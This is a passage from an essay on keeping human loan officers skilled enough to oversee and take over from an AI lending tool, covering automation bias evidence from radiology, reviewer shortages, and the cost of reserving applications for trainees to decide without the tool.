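Loss of skill matters most when the tool stops working. Gaube and colleagues list handover, where people take over when the AI fails, as one form of oversight. The chief risk officer's right to suspend the loan tool depends on somebody still being able to decide applications by hand. If the officers have spent three years only reviewing refusals, they may be slow and unsure when they have to decide applications themselves. Deciding some applications without seeing the tool's answer would keep them in practice, and the bank already needs a sample of such decisions to measure how much the tool influences the officers.

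### Where will the next reviewers come from?

Loan officers and claims handlers traditionally learned by doing simple cases, making mistakes and having someone correct them. Companies often automate these cases first. A KPMG partner in India, writing in Business Today, calls this a paradox, because overseeing AI requires experienced people, but AI removes the work that gave them their experience.

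Evidence from medicine suggests that experience helps people resist wrong AI outputs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with such outputs more often. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That is much closer to the inexperienced group's result than to the most experienced group's, so a couple of years on the job may not be enough to prevent these errors.

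Using AI during training could slow learning further. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes a concern that trainees' reasoning will weaken if they treat a language model as a source of answers. It also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve the immediate diagnosis, while its convenience may lead trainees to come up with fewer ideas of their own. Much of this literature is opinion and surveys, so the long-term effect is uncertain.

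The shortage of reviewers may come before the effect on juniors. The KPMG partner describes a team that used to review 50 decisions a day and may soon face 500. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time for each decision from almost ten minutes to less than one. Reviewing is also often seen as a dead end, so few people want the job. A bank that can't find enough competent reviewers for a tool should restrict or postpone its use, because hiring people who can't do the job adds sign-offs without improving oversight.

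The KPMG partner suggests practical remedies, including moving juniors through hands-on work, having them review cases alongside the AI, and building libraries of cases with planted errors for practice. The partner also suggests drawing the first reviewers from experienced staff whose jobs AI has changed, and giving reviewers a clear path into other roles, such as AI governance, risk or product work. KPMG advises companies on AI, and the partner reports no results for any of these ideas. The case libraries have the most support, since they resemble the training in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

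Juniors who review cases alongside the AI will learn more if they commit to a decision before seeing its answer and later find out what happened. A trainee who simply reads the tool's answer and agrees learns only what the tool recommends. Trainees learn about lending when, for example, they approve a loan in March and see in November that the borrower has missed three payments.

This kind of training costs money. If the bank reserves 2,000 applications a year for trainees to decide without the tool, at 30 minutes each, it gives up 1,000 hours, or more than half of a full-time job, plus the time of the senior officers who check them. The applications can't all be easy, so some applicants would get a slower answer. Each bank will be tempted to let its competitors pay for training and then hire their staff, but if they all do this, there will be no trained staff to hire in ten years.

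AI may be good enough by then to need few reviewers, at least for invoices and meeting notes. But a bank that stops training people now can't quickly reverse the decision if that forecast is wrong, because new officers would need ten years to gain ten years' experience. Reserving 2,000 of 40,000 applications is a fairly small step that keeps the choice open.
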